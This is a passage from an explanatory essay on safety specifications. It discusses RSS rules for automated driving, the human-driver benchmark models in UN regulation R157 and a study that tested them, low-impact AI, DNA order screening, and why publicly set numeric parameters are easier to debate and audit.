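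Nine years later, researchers still use RSS, and its approach has influenced standards. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving services that run partly outside the car. In 2022, IEEE's working group on the behavioural safety of automated driving systems published a standard that lists the assumptions about other road users' "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour that developers must consider. The group's 2024 guidance covers ways to find suitable values, so developers still have to choose numbers. IEEE states that following these documents does not guarantee a safe system.

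The main practical difficulty has been the variety of driving conditions. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that a following distance long enough for an icy hill would make a car useless on a dry, flat road. It proposes dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets and proving safety for each one. The car then has to recognise which set it is in, so the proof also depends on its sensors.

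### Compared with which driver?

R157, a United Nations regulation for automated lane-keeping, compares the system with a "competent and careful" human driver. If that driver could not have prevented a crash, the crash can count as unpreventable under the regulation. Assuming a slower reaction time for the driver therefore makes the test easier for the system to pass.

The regulation describes this driver with two mathematical models. In the first, the driver notices a car cutting in once it has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. The regulation doesn't explain why it uses these values, though a document from Japan's car industry gives some background.

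Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 near-crashes recorded on American roads. They removed the real driver's braking from each recording and let each model brake instead. The first model generally braked later than the drivers had, and crashed in three cases. The second braked much earlier than the drivers, and the researchers judged it overly careful.

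The drivers in these recordings had all avoided a crash, and the sample left out distracted drivers, so it may overstate how well people drive. But the regulation's standard is a competent and careful driver rather than an average one, and on this evidence neither model represents such a driver well.

### Exceptions and useful work

Low-impact requirements need exceptions because a system with no effects cannot do anything useful. Rules for driving need exceptions for the same reason. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that a car is careful only if it never affects other road users. Such a car could change lanes only into a gap large enough that nobody else had to slow down, and in heavy traffic it would block the road. Designers therefore have to permit some effects, which requires describing them.

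Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, illustrates the problem with a low-impact AI whose task is to cure cancer. If the AI has to leave everything except the cancer as it would have been, the best plan may be one in which the cured patient still dies. Adding the patient's survival to the list of permitted effects isn't enough, because a surviving patient also goes back to work, spends money and perhaps has children. The designers can't list every such effect, and permitting everything that follows from the cure would also permit the drug's harmful side effects. They need a description that separates the good consequences from the bad, which is close to a definition of harm.

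Companies that make DNA to order, for example, compare customers' sequences with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins. Experts have judged what belongs in the databases, but research and medicine need exceptions. The US list of regulated pathogens includes the anthrax bacterium but exempts a weakened strain that vets use to vaccinate livestock. Dangerous organisms also share many genes with harmless relatives, so flagging every resemblance would have held up a lot of ordinary research. American screening guidance from 2010 therefore told companies to check whether an order's closest match was a listed organism.

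These lists describe sequences, but people care about what the sequences do. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported that AI design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of them. The study was done on computers, so it did not show that the redesigned toxins would work. The updated software caught most, but not all, of the designs judged most likely to work.

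### When a public number is better than a learned concept

Even if human judgement always returns, where it returns matters. Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to determine which risks a specification accepts. People can debate a braking rate or a percentile more easily than a learned concept of harm that nobody can read. Olleja and colleagues could test the regulation's imaginary driver because its reaction times were published, and anyone who thinks 0.75 seconds is too long can argue for a shorter time.

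People can also calculate how much an error in a public number matters. Suppose regulators assume that no car brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, but the car in front brakes at 10. In the example above, the front car stops 5 metres sooner than the formula allows for. The rear car may then hit it, but at no more than about 23 kilometres per hour, provided that the other assumptions hold. A small error in B therefore has a limited effect on the outcome. There is usually no such calculation for a learned concept of harm.

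This advantage depends on people continuing to set the number. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts how nearby vehicles will move, infers some RSS parameters, including braking limits, from recordings of traffic. The inferred values suit different roads better and avoid needless caution. But the braking limit may be too low if nobody in the recordings braked very hard, and there is no public decision for anyone to challenge.

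A list of sequences can be public too, but a small error in it can have serious consequences. A list of a thousand entries that leaves out one dangerous virus is 99.9 per cent complete but gives no protection against that virus. Like seL4's list of assumptions, a published list also shows attackers where to look.

Auditing a number helps least when the specification limits the wrong variable. In the bread disaster, inspectors could have checked the 10-gram limit every week and found it correct. A 1-gram limit would have stopped the 2-gram sample from leaving in one delivery, but the sample could have left in two weekly deliveries of 1 gram each. Even with a limit of zero, the design could still have been sent over the text line.
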